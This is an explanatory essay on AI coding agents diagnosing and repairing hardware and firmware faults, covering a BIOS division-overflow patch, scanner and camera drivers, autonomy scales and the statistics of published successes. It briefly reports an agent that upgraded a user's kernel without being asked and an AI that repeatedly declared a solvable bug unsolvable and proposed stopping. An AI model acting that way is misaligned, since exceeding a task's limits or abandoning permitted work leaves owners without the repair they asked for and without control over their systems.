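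The computer used the motherboard of an eMachines EL1200, a cheap desktop from 2008. The board has two memory slots and officially accepts 2 GB in each. Brown had installed 4 GB in each. Linux ran normally and the memory passed every test, but when Brown pressed F2 during startup to open the BIOS setup, the screen went black except for a flashing cursor, and Brown had to restart the computer. The setup opened with two 2 GB modules installed.

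Brown had already tried several BIOS updates, which made no difference. In a riskier experiment, Brown took newer startup code from another motherboard's BIOS and built it into this one, but that didn't help either. Brown put the project aside in 2021 because tracing the fault through machine code by hand would have been exhausting.

Claude Code took a little over half an hour to explain the fault and produce a patched BIOS. It found the fault in a small routine that displays the amount of memory in each slot.

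To show a number on the screen, a program has to convert it into separate digits. It divides the number by 10, and the remainder is the last digit. Then it divides the quotient by 10 to get the next digit, and so on. For 2048, the first division gives 204 with remainder 8, the second 20 with remainder 4, the third 2 with remainder 0, and the fourth 0 with remainder 2. The remainders, read from last to first, are the digits of 2048.

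For each slot, the BIOS used a division instruction whose quotient must fit in 8 bits, so it can be at most 255. A 2 GB module has 2,048 MB, and 2048/10 gives a quotient of 204. A 4 GB module has 4,096 MB, and 4096/10 gives 409, which is too large. When the quotient is too large, the processor raises an exception, abandoning the calculation and jumping to a routine for handling errors. The BIOS evidently had no routine that could recover, so the setup hung. By this arithmetic, the display works for modules of up to 2,559 MB.

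The setup also shows the total memory, which is 4,096 MB with two 2 GB modules. Displaying this total did not cause a fault because the code used a larger division instruction, whose 16-bit quotient can hold numbers up to 65,535. The fault therefore depended on the size of a single module, not the total.

Claude Code inferred from this that the setup would also hang with 4 GB if all of it was in one module. This contradicted Brown's description, in which the setup hung with 8 GB and worked with 4 GB. Brown installed a single 4 GB module, and the setup hung.

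| Memory installed | If the total must not exceed 4 GB | If no module may exceed 2,559 MB | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two 2 GB modules | Setup opens | Setup opens | Setup opened |
| One 4 GB module | Setup opens | Setup hangs | Setup hung |
| Two 4 GB modules | Setup hangs | Setup hangs | Setup hung |

Before this test, Brown's observations fitted either explanation. A limit on total memory would have been the natural guess, because 4 GB is both the board's official maximum and the most memory that a 32-bit address can reach. Testing a single module distinguished the two explanations, and Claude Code predicted the result before anyone had tried it. A wrong diagnosis could easily have failed this test, whereas the diagnosis that olekgor's agent gave for the Wi-Fi card, for example, only had to fit what the owner had already reported.

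The test does not prove that the division was at fault, because any other code that mishandled a 4 GB module would have produced the same hang. To rule out other code, Brown needed a BIOS in which only the division had changed.

The first attempt at a new BIOS disabled the board. Brown wrote the file to the board's flash chip from Linux, and the writing tool finished by printing "VERIFIED". After the restart, the processor fan turned but nothing else happened. The tool had checked only that the chip contained an exact copy of the file, not whether the file was a working BIOS.

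Brown described the result to Claude Code, which found its mistake within six minutes. A BIOS compresses much of its code to save space. Claude Code had unpacked the section with the faulty routine, changed it and put it back without compressing it again. This made the section larger and moved everything behind it. Three of the modules that moved, including `MEMINIT.BIN`, have to stay at fixed places on the chip unless somebody also updates the pointers to them. Claude Code had diagnosed the fault correctly, but the way it packaged the repair stopped the computer from starting.

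For the second image, Claude Code spent ten minutes writing its own compression program so that the changed section would no longer displace the others. Brown asked for more review and testing this time, because reviving the board was difficult. Claude Code then wrote a simple simulator of the processor in Python and ran the patched routine in it with the values for 8 GB, to check that it no longer crashed. It also ran the BIOS's own decompression code on the newly compressed section to check that the BIOS could unpack it.

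The first image had received no comparable test. Simulating the routine would not have exposed the image's fault, because the routine was correct but the modules behind it were in the wrong place. Comparing the module positions before and after the change would have exposed it.

Brown still had to revive the board. The computer could not start, so it could not write to its own BIOS chip, and Brown used an external programmer, which connects directly to the chip. The programmer did not detect the chip at first, apparently because the rest of the board was drawing current from it. Brown heated the chip's power pin with a soldering iron, lifted the pin off the board and slid insulating tape underneath. The programmer then worked, and Brown used it to restore the original BIOS from a backup. Brown soldered the pin back down, started the computer and wrote the second image.

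This time the setup opened and showed 8 GB. Claude Code had replaced the 8-bit division for the two slots with 16-bit division and fit the new instructions into the space of the old ones. The fault is arithmetic, and 4096 divided by 10 is always 409, so an image that opens the setup once with two 4 GB modules will very probably do so again. One successful start would prove little for an intermittent fault, such as a laptop that sometimes fails to wake. Together, the successful start and the correct prediction are strong evidence that Claude Code found the root cause.

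Some of the necessary knowledge was public. Hobbyists often modify the same part of this family of BIOSes, mostly to remove a 64 GB limit on hard disks. Brown searched for a description of the memory fault and found none, though an expert may well know about it already. Brown estimates that finding the fault without AI would have taken weeks.

The failed first image did little harm because the board was a spare and Brown had a backup, a chip programmer and the skill to solder a single pin. Most owners have none of these and would have had to take the computer to a repair shop or replace the motherboard.

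### Schaller's scanner and camera

Schaller (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, describes a film scanner that had no usable Linux driver. Christian Schaller, a director of software engineering at the Linux company Red Hat, had inherited a box of family negatives and bought a Plustek OpticFilm 8200i to scan them because Linux supported that model. But the manufacturer had changed the controller chip without renaming the scanner. SANE, the standard collection of scanner drivers for Linux, had a driver for the old chip but not for the new one.

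Schaller asked Claude Code to help write a driver for his scanner, made no progress for a long time and set the work aside for several months. He then read how Tom Crider, a Linux developer also known as GloriousEggroll, had repaired a mouse driver by giving an agent full control of a Windows installation. Schaller pasted Crider's post into Claude Code and asked for the same setup for the scanner.

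The manufacturer's Windows driver knows how to operate the scanner, and the messages it sends over the USB cable can be observed without opening the driver. The method has four steps:

1. Windows runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Linux. Linux passes the real scanner through to it, and the manufacturer's driver performs a scan.
2. A Linux tool called `usbmon` records every message between Windows and the scanner. It works outside the virtual machine, so Windows cannot detect it.
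3. The unfinished Linux driver performs the same scan, and `usbmon` records that too.
4. The agent compares the two recordings. Each difference is a possible mistake in the Linux driver.

If someone scans the same negative at two resolutions and the Windows recordings differ only in one number near the start, that number probably sets the resolution. The agent can test this by changing the number in the Linux driver and looking at the scan. People can do this too. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux’s Undocumented Driver Problem* that developers were already working from USB recordings in 2004. An agent can read thousands of lines of recordings without getting bored, which helps because the work, according to Schaller, needs patience more than brilliance and usually takes weeks.

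With the Windows recordings, Schaller had a first recognisable scan within a few hours. A few days later, he considered the driver nearly perfect. It supports colour and greyscale scans from 300 to 7,200 dots per inch. It can also scan in infrared, which helps remove dust and scratches from the picture.

This case is more informative than a plain success because the same person had already tried the same task with the same product, and that attempt stalled. Schaller thinks the second attempt benefited both from the recordings, which gave the agent a correct example to compare its own driver with, and from improvements to Claude Code in the intervening months. Nobody ran the newer version without the recordings, or the older version with them, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

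Schaller then discovered that somebody had added support for the new chip to SANE between the two attempts. As on Coker's workstation, other developers had already solved the problem, and a search at the start of the second attempt might have saved several days. This complicates the evidence a little, because the SANE driver was public while Claude Code was working, and an agent with web access could in principle have found it. Schaller does not report that Claude Code used it, and writes that his method traces every constant in the new driver back to a recording. He has published scans of the same negative made with both drivers, so readers can judge the new driver against the SANE one.

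After the scanner, Schaller turned to the camera in his Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon laptop. The camera already had a Linux driver, but its pictures were dark, especially towards the edges, and had a yellow-green tint. Because the camera is not a USB device, Schaller could not record its traffic as he had the scanner's. The agent instead searched the Windows side for configuration files, registry entries and the firmware tables that describe the hardware. Vaughan-Nichols adds that Schaller's tools deliberately leave the manufacturer's executable driver files alone.

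Schaller started the job in the morning and had a much better picture by the end of the day. The agent had found faults in two places, the kernel's driver for the image sensor and libcamera, the software that turns the sensor's raw data into a picture. Vaughan-Nichols lists five:

- The software handled the cropping of the image incorrectly.
- The definition of a register for test patterns had the wrong size.
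- The limit on the sensor's amplification was too low, which probably explains the dark pictures.
- A correction for the lens, which lets less light through to the edges, was missing.
- The white-balance calculation mixed numbers from incompatible scales, which probably explains the tint.

It is easy to mix up scales when working with camera data. The value 255 is the brightest possible in 8-bit data but only about a quarter of the maximum in 10-bit data. According to Schaller, the white-balance fault affects other cameras that deliver 10-bit or 12-bit raw data, so the correction could help owners of other laptops.

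That depends on the Linux developers who maintain the code. By 19 October 2026, Schaller had submitted the kernel patches to them, and Wim Taymans was reviewing the libcamera patches. In Vaughan-Nichols's account, neither set had been accepted. So far, the evidence for the repair is Schaller's own comparison of pictures taken before and after it on one laptop. He says the colours are better than they look in the pictures, because the room was fairly dark by the end. Photographing a printed colour chart under a fixed lamp would have been a better test.

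Schaller has also published a general version of the tools, called hw-harness, for use with Claude Code or Codex. For the scanner and the camera, he used scripts he had written specifically for them with Claude's help, so a reader who tries hw-harness is not repeating his experiment exactly. In an earlier post, *Using AI to create some hardware tools and bring back the past* (March 2026), Schaller wrote that AI speeds up a person's work enormously but tends to fall short as a fully autonomous system.

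### Schroeder's mirror

Schaller could look at a scan or a camera picture and tell the agent what was wrong with it. In September 2026, Justin Schroeder tried to let an agent see the screen for itself. The agent ran on an older Intel MacBook with Omarchy, a version of Linux, and was working on the driver for the laptop's AMD Radeon graphics chip. Because the laptop's webcam faces the user, the agent used it to watch the screen in a mirror.

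A screenshot can miss a display fault because it copies the picture the computer has assembled in memory, before the graphics chip sends it to the panel. The chip sends the picture line by line, with the right timing and colour corrections. If an error in the driver disrupts this stage, the panel can be black, discoloured or frozen while the screenshot looks perfect. *MacBook looking at itself in a mirror to self-improve*, a short blog post about the picture of the set-up, quotes this explanation from the chatbot Grok, which had answered a question about the picture on X. The explanation is technically sound, but it does not come from Schroeder, who may also have had other reasons for the set-up.

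With the mirror, the agent can roughly detect display faults that aren't logged. Through the webcam, it can easily distinguish a black screen from a lit one and can probably recognise a strong colour shift or a frozen picture. A flicker that lasts a few milliseconds can fall between two frames. Slight colour errors are also hard to judge, because the webcam adds its own errors and the light in the room changes the result, as Schaller found with his camera.

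The mirror would have helped less with Torvalds's fault. The compositor never produced a picture, so its error messages already showed that something was wrong. A webcam would have confirmed the black screen on each of the 18 boots, but the hard part was finding what had overwritten the index.

Press headlines claimed more for Schroeder's experiment than the blog post did. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Old MacBook uses a mirror, webcam, and AI agent* describes the laptop as coding its own graphics drivers. Udinmwen (2026), in *An AI agent now checks its own driver code*, presents the experiment as a way to do without human testers, and one version of the headline adds that no programmer was in the loop. The blog post describes an agent working on better support for the Radeon chip, and improving an existing driver is a much smaller task than writing one.

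There is not enough evidence to tell whether the repair worked. The picture shows a laptop monitoring itself in a mirror during the attempt, and it would look the same whether the driver was getting better or worse. It also does not show how often Schroeder restarted the machine, corrected the agent or told it to continue. To count as a repair, the case would need a description of the original fault, the change to the driver, and a series of cold boots and wake-ups in which the panel displayed correctly. A patch that owners of the same MacBook could test would be better still.

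## How much of the work the agent did

In the account of the BIOS repair, Brown asks whether it was Brown's own project and answers "Not really". Brown had given Claude Code only simple guidance and tested what it said to test. Torvalds, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, says he had to push his helper. Splitting each repair into separate jobs makes it easier to see how much the agent did.

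### Who did which job

| Job | Torvalds: black screen | Brown: BIOS setup | Schaller: scanner and camera | Schroeder: MacBook graphics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the fault | Torvalds | Brown | Schaller | Not reported |
| Supplying context | AI, through debugging code; Torvalds's share not reported | Brown: a copy of the BIOS and a description of the hang | Schaller: the method and the devices; Claude Code: the recordings | Webcam and mirror |
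| Designing tests | AI, with Torvalds guiding | Claude Code | Claude Code, following Crider's method | Not reported |
| Physical steps | 18 boots, by whom not reported | Brown | Schaller | Not reported |
| Persisting after setbacks | Torvalds | Both | Schaller | Not reported |
| Undoing damage | No damage reported | Brown | No damage reported | Not reported |
| Verifying | Torvalds, according to a press report | Claude Code in simulation, Brown on the machine | Schaller | Agent, through the webcam; outcome not reported |
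| Deciding to stop | Torvalds, who overruled the AI | Brown | Schaller | Not reported |

Most of this comparison excludes Schroeder's case. In the other three cases, a person chose the fault and decided when the work was finished, and the agent did most of the reading, coding and analysis in between.

King of Computer Media's *Even the Father of Linux gives it a thumbs-up!* (2026) credits Torvalds with reading the reserved memory page to check the diagnosis. But the AI wrote the published explanation of the fix, so either of them could have thought of this check. Schaller verified the result more thoroughly than his before-and-after pictures suggest. In a controlled low-light test, he measured a rise in the camera's frame brightness from 31.1 to 90.9. The colour balance also moved close to that of a USB webcam, although blue remained about 17% too weak.

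### Hands, information and judgement

A person who intervenes in a repair can contribute physical work, information or judgement. Physical work includes restarting the computer, swapping a memory module and soldering a pin. Telling the agent that the screen stayed black provides information. Judgement means making decisions about the investigation itself, such as rejecting a wrong theory, choosing another method or refusing to believe that a fault is unsolvable.

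The kinds of help a person gives the agent bear differently on autonomy because some are much easier to replace than others. A remote power switch can restart a computer without changing the agent's reasoning, so the 18 boots in Torvalds's case reveal little about the AI. A camera or a better log can supply much of the information a person would otherwise provide. When Schaller wrote a control program for a webcam, he gave it a function for taking screenshots of itself so that Claude could check its own changes without waiting for him. Such tools can't replace judgement, and if a person has to tell the agent that its theory is wrong, the person has done part of the diagnosis.

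Interventions often combine different kinds of help. Reviving Brown's board required soldering, but first somebody had to work out why the programmer did not detect the chip. That required judgement, though not about the original fault. Brown's opening prompt was mostly information, but it ended with "It should be possible to fix." Nobody can tell from one run whether that sentence made Claude Code more persistent.

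Approvals also vary in how much the owner contributes. An owner exercises judgement by reading and understanding a command before allowing it, but not by repeatedly pressing Enter without reading.

### The person as hands and eyes

Brown's repair is the best evidence that the person contributed little beyond physical work and observation. Brown describes four messages to Claude Code: the opening prompt, the news that the first image had disabled the board, permission to write a compression program, and a request for more testing. The first two mainly gave information, and the third accepted Claude Code's proposal. Only the fourth changed the plan, and the extra review found nothing wrong, so the second image would probably have worked without it.

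If the motherboard had been on a test bench with a remote power switch, a flash programmer wired permanently to the BIOS chip and a camera facing the monitor, Claude Code could have written the first image to the chip, seen that no picture appeared, restored the backup and looked for its mistake. Someone would still have had to swap memory modules to test the single 4 GB module, but Claude Code had delivered its diagnosis and a patched image before Brown ran that test.

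Brown calls the role a "human feedback loop" and notes that it made the repair slower. On this view, a case report with many human interventions may describe a capable agent working on a badly equipped computer. The same could be true of much of Schaller's scanner work, which sped up once the agent could operate Windows itself.

Newer models may also need less judgement from their users. For months, Schaller asked Claude to revive XMMS, an old music player, and Claude failed each time. Opus 4.6 then produced a working version in a couple of hours, with no input from Schaller after the first instruction. This was a software port, not a repair, but it shows that observations about what agents cannot do alone can quickly go out of date.

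### The person who refused to stop

Torvalds's case supports the opposite view. The AI proposed writing a report after concluding that the fault was unsolvable, and being able to see the screen or reboot the machine would not have changed that conclusion. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* argues that a user who didn't understand the code would have accepted this answer and ended the repair there. The article also suggests that Torvalds would have found the bug without AI, only more slowly.

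Knowing when to tell an agent to "keep going" takes expertise, because somebody has to tell a difficult fault from a hopeless one. A short script could send the same message whenever the agent stops, but it would send it on every fault, including the one in the Windows laptop, where Codex lacked evidence rather than persistence. Torvalds had good grounds for optimism because his fault returned on every cold boot, went away when he restarted one program, and lay in code that he could read and change.

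Without the session log, it is also unclear how much direction he gave the AI when he pushed it. Linuxiac reports that he guided the process, but in his own note he says only that he insisted. If he suggested where to look, the AI did less of the diagnosis than if he merely told it to continue.

The repair of Schaller's scanner also supports the second view in one respect, because Schaller himself recognised that Crider's method would suit his problem. In his March 2026 post, he wrote that all the agents he had tried needed continuous steering and that, left alone, they repeated themselves without making progress or took unusable shortcuts more often than not. Claude once told him that a component for drawing 3D graphics inside a window was beyond its capabilities. Schaller switched to other software and had not asked again when he wrote the post, though Torvalds might have done so.

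People can sometimes supply the necessary judgement without deep knowledge of the faulty component. Schaller says he lacks in-depth knowledge of this kind of driver work, although Vaughan-Nichols calls him a long-time kernel developer. In *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude*, a security engineer describes using Claude to build a modern driver for an old touchscreen table. The engineer had no experience of Windows kernel development but required Claude to study the original driver, write down what it learned, and then build the new driver from those notes alone. Schaller and the engineer mainly contributed experience of organising technical work.

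Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's apparent expertise at the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, users rated as novices reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for every other group. The researchers compared sessions of similar type, value, subject and date.

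These figures support It's FOSS's argument less strongly than they first appear to. Most of the benefit of expertise came in the step from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge may be enough. Novices also achieved at least partial success in 60% of their troubled sessions. The expertise rating can also be circular, because Claude based it partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. For example, Claude Code corrected Brown about the memory, which would lower Brown's rating.

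Most of the interventions that the owners describe supplied physical help or information. The owner's judgement still decided the outcome in two of the three well-documented cases, the exception being Brown's repair. Without it, Torvalds's session would have ended with a report and Schaller's driver would have remained set aside. The camera repair is harder to classify, because Schaller doesn't record how often he stepped in.

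Developers are also trying to hand over some of this judgement to agents. *From Workarounds to Root Causes* (2026) describes agents that debug browser graphics software, using written reviewer prompts to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. In about two hours of active work, the agents found a workaround for a small graphics program that returned zeros in Chrome on Apple's processors. But people still exercise some judgement before the agents start, because they have to write the reviewer prompts.

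### Placing the repairs on a scale

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and also mentions the levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role. The last column is an estimate because Feng and colleagues did not rate these repairs.

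| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Coker's questions to ChatGPT |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | Torvalds, if he chose where to look |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent leads | Schaller's scanner; Torvalds, if he only pushed |
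| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles, supplies passwords, approves important actions | Most of Brown's repair |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | None |

Schroeder's case has no place in the table because nobody has reported what Schroeder did while the agent worked.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Claude Code accepts messages and corrections, so by that definition it cannot reach level 5, even if its owner says nothing. In the XMMS port, Schaller behaved like an observer, but he could have intervened at any time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an assessment from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That assessment can be true even if agents finish single tasks alone.

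The scale also treats soldering a part much like entering a password. Both remove an obstacle the agent cannot remove itself, so a person could spend a whole day on physical work and still count as an approver. A level given to a computer repair therefore needs a note saying which kind of help the person gave.

People also sometimes give more help than the agent needs. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first works alone. If it fails, a person gives slightly more help in each new round until it succeeds, and the least help it needs to succeed determines its level of autonomy. A case report records only the help that the owner happened to give. Brown's request for more testing may have been unnecessary. Torvalds's insistence was needed in his session, but another run of the same AI might not have tried to give up.

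### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people use Claude Code in ordinary work. The researchers measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Brown waited a little over half an hour for the first diagnosis. If that was a single turn, it would have been among the longest 0.1% of turns at the start of the period, although Brown used a newer model and the comparison is rough.

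Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would need more correction. The approval figures are out of date because Claude Code still asked for permission by default when they were collected.

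Claude also stopped on its own, for reasons similar to the three kinds of intervention. In 35% of the stops that the researchers analysed, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which calls for judgement. In 21%, it stopped to get diagnostic information or test results, which Brown supplied for much of the BIOS repair. In another 12%, it needed a password or other access. When users interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

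In Anthropic's later study of expertise, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude. Brown's session was less typical because Claude Code seems to have chosen the approach as well as the individual steps.

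*AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, similarly reports that the average session is very short, but the longest 0.1% of agent runs exceed an hour. More than 80% of long turns involved little supervision.

Neither Anthropic study reports separate figures for repairs to personal computers, and software development dominates the data. Sessions spent fixing something broken made up 26% of the later study's sample, but most of these involved faults in code. The later study also leaves out agents that run without an interactive session, which may be the least supervised. In both studies, Anthropic studied its own product, and Claude classified the sessions, including whether they succeeded and the reasons for stopping.

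Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent that waits twenty minutes for a kernel to build has a long turn without making any decisions. The data also measure how much freedom people gave Claude rather than how much it could have used well. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This suggests that the reduced supervision did no great harm there, although the models also improved over those months.

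### Carrying out a task and choosing one

Autonomy can also mean that an agent chooses its own goals, which goes much further than finishing an assigned repair alone. Anthropic's informal definition covers both, describing a highly autonomous agent as one that "makes its own decisions about what to do and how to do it". Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't include choosing goals, since even a level 5 agent starts with a request from a user.

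Brown, Torvalds and Schaller each brought the agent a fault that already bothered them. Claude Code showed initiative when it corrected Brown's description of the memory problem, but it did so to answer his question. The agent that upgraded Shlegeris's kernel without being asked failed to respect the limits of its task, but this is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own.

None of the four repair accounts describes an agent that noticed a fault unprompted, decided it was worth repairing and began work. An agent that did this would show more initiative than the agents in these accounts, but the computer's owner would probably have installed it to look for faults.

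## What a single success can and cannot show

In Brown's repair, Claude Code found a defect in the machine code of a BIOS. That one success refutes the claim that coding agents can never find such defects, however many later attempts fail.

A reported repair counts as a counterexample only if it was real and the agent did the work. Brown's case meets both conditions well. Torvalds's repair was also real, but the AI declared the fault unsolvable several times and he kept the investigation going. His case refutes the claim that AI is useless for debugging a kernel driver, but it does not show whether an agent could have found the fault without him.

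Headlines tend to broaden the claim. The fault in Brown's case was an arithmetic mistake that caused the same hang every time. It was in a BIOS small enough to fit on a one-megabyte chip, and Claude Code had a complete copy of that BIOS. This one case doesn't show that agents can repair firmware in general. The embedded controller in the Windows laptop also runs firmware, but Codex had no copy of its firmware to read.

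A single success can show that agents are able to do a task, but a single failure rarely shows that they are unable to. An agent can fail because it lacks a permission, because the network drops, or through bad luck. Schaller's first attempt at a scanner driver stalled, but his second, with recordings and a newer version of Claude Code, worked. A single attempt also doesn't show how often agents succeed, which owners need to know when deciding whether to hand over their only laptop.

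### From one repair to a rate

If an agent tries once to repair each fault in a random sample from a defined set, the results limit what its true success rate can plausibly be. This range is usually given as an exact 95% interval. The interval excludes a low rate if an agent with that rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as the observed result, and a high rate if an agent with that rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing at least as badly.

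An agent with a success rate of *p* succeeds in a single attempt with probability *p*, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate after one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. The probability of ten successes in ten attempts is *p*¹⁰, which falls to 0.025 when *p* is about 0.69, so the interval would then run from about 69% to 100%.

| Result | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
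| --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 35 of 35 | 90% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |

An agent needs 35 successes without a failure before the lower limit reaches about 90%.

The third-best record in the table belongs to a real user. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Filippo Valsorda, who reported "three out of three one-shot debugging hits with no help" from Claude. Valsorda used only Claude's account of where each bug was, not its corrections. For that purpose, even a success rate at the bottom of the interval, 29%, could be good enough, though it would be far too low for an agent that writes directly to a BIOS chip. If checking a diagnosis takes ten minutes and a correct one saves an hour, asking the agent saves time on average when more than one diagnosis in six is right, and 29% is well above that.

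The interval also depends on what counts as an attempt. Claude Code produced two BIOS images for Brown, and the first disabled the board. This is one success in one attempt if we count projects, but one in two if we count images, which gives an interval of about 1% to 99%. Brown had also used the agent on earlier projects. In *fixing an emachines el1200 bios bug with claude*, Brown (2026) mentions "some success" with earlier bug fixes and reverse engineering, but doesn't give the number of successes or attempts.

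Those missing attempts matter a great deal when many people try an agent. If an agent repairs only 10% of the faults that owners give it, and 20 owners each try it once, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 88%. With a success rate of 1% and 300 owners, it is about 95%. An owner whose computer was repaired can truthfully write that the agent fixed it at the first attempt.

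### Which attempts owners publish

Owners choose which repair attempts to write about, and that choice can mislead readers more than the small number of reports does. A simple model, with entirely invented inputs, shows by how much.

Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 repairs and 300 succeed. If owners publish accounts of 10% of the successes and 1% of the failures, there will be 30 accounts of successes and 7 of failures. Successes would then make up 81% of the published accounts, although the agent succeeded in 30% of its attempts.

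The odds of success among published accounts equal the true odds times the ratio of the publication rate for successes to the rate for failures. Here the true odds are 3 to 7 and the ratio is 10, so the published odds are 30 to 7. The next table gives the share of successes among published accounts for other values.

| True success rate | Owners publish both equally often | Successes 10 times as often | Successes 50 times as often |
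| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 85% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% |

If about five in six posts describe successes, the agent could succeed 30% of the time or only 10%, depending on how much more often owners post successes than failures. Reading more posts doesn't help, because the same selection affects them too. If owners publish only successes, every account describes a success whether the true rate is 1% or 99%, and the accounts show only that the rate is above zero.

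Torvalds's account was filtered in this way because he wrote it in a commit message, the explanation that accompanies a change to the Linux kernel. A debugging session that ends without a fix produces no change and therefore no commit message. He may or may not have had other sessions in which the AI was right to give up.

Owners also have a reason to publish disasters, which make better stories than repairs. When the first image disabled the motherboard, Brown was already imagining a post titled "Claude turned my computer into a fancy paperweight." Suppose that 20 of the model's 700 failures destroy data or disable the computer, and that owners publish half of those. The total rises to about 47 posts. Disasters then make up 21% of the posts but only 2% of the attempts, and successes fall from 81% to 64% of the posts. Ordinary failures, in which an agent spends an afternoon on a fault, finds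 nothing and breaks nothing, are underreported. They make up 68% of the attempts but only about 15% of the posts.

Owners may also save their hardest faults for agents. Brown had lived with the BIOS hang for seven years, and a fault that has lasted that long is probably harder to fix than average. A success rate on such faults would understate how well an agent handles everyday problems. Publishing even a success can bring disapproval, and Brown expected the post to upset some of the blog's readers.

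Nobody can estimate the combined size of these effects without knowing how many attempts go unpublished. If one owner decided in advance to report how an agent handled the next ten faults, whether or not it fixed them, those results would be better evidence of the success rate than reports from ten owners of one spectacular repair each.

### Other explanations of an apparent repair

The discussion so far has assumed that the successes were genuine. In practice, an owner sees only that the fault was there before the agent worked and gone afterwards, which can happen in several ways without the agent having repaired anything.

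An intermittent fault can stop by itself. Owners tend to ask for help when a fault is at its worst, and it will often ease off after that whatever anyone does. A long, steady history before the repair is good evidence that the fault did not stop by itself. Brown's BIOS hung with two 4 GB modules in 2019 and still did so in 2026, and Torvalds's screen stayed black on every cold boot. The freezing Windows laptop has no such history, so its good spell after the switch to ordinary sleep is weaker evidence that the switch fixed it. When a fault is intermittent, the owner has to test the repair repeatedly, and the rarer the fault was, the more clean starts are needed.

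The best single test of whether the agent's change fixed the fault is to undo it. If the Wi-Fi disappears when the owner switches off the agent's new service and comes back when the owner switches it on again, a coincidence would require the Wi-Fi to have recovered on its own twice, at exactly the right moments. The test takes a few minutes for most software faults, but undoing a BIOS change means rewriting the chip, and undoing a driver change may mean rebuilding the kernel.

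Undoing the change also helps when an update or a reboot may have been the real cure. Agents often install new packages during a repair, and a session usually includes at least one restart, so three or four things may have changed by the time the fault is gone. This is a particular problem on new hardware like olekgor's IdeaPad, because kernel developers are still adding support for it, and a system service that was necessary in November may no longer be needed by March. The owner needs the kernel, driver and firmware versions from before and after the repair to rule out an update, and one restart with no other change to rule out a reboot. Brown's case avoids this problem too, since neither BIOS updates nor restarts had cured the hang.

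In Torvalds's case, almost any driver change that altered the order in which pages were handed out could have moved the compositor's index off the damaged page and produced a working screen without fixing the defect. A less careful investigator could have mistaken this for a repair, and the screen might have kept working until a later update moved the index back. Counting successful boots could not have exposed the mistake. Torvalds ruled out this possibility by reserving the suspect page and reading what the hardware had written there. His commit message does not include the number of cold boots he tried after the fix, but that number matters less given what he found on the page.

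Sometimes an agent repairs a fault without working out the fix itself. It may have found the fix on a forum or learned it in training. This matters for predicting how well the agent will handle other faults, since an agent that relies on known fixes should do well on common laptops with well-known faults and badly on a fault that nobody has described.

This explanation is hard to exclude. *Claude Code Fixed My Screensaving* describes a screensaver bug in the XFCE desktop that Claude Code traced and repaired in five or six hours. The owner, who has decades of Linux experience, edited no files but asked "a couple of leading questions", which may have supplied some of the diagnosis. The owner also found "no direct reports in the wild". That is decent evidence that the bug was unreported, but a web search covers only part of a model's training data, and a search for a symptom can miss a post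 that describes the cause in other words. Brown's search has the same limits. A log of every web page the agent opened would show whether it found the fix online. Ruling out recall from training would require a fault that arose after the model's training ended, or one so specific to a machine that nobody else could have reported it.

The defect in Torvalds's driver is a better case in this respect. The faulty line was still in the public source code he was running, so if anyone had posted a correction, it had not reached the developers who maintain the driver. An AI could have read the line many times in training without ever seeing the fix.

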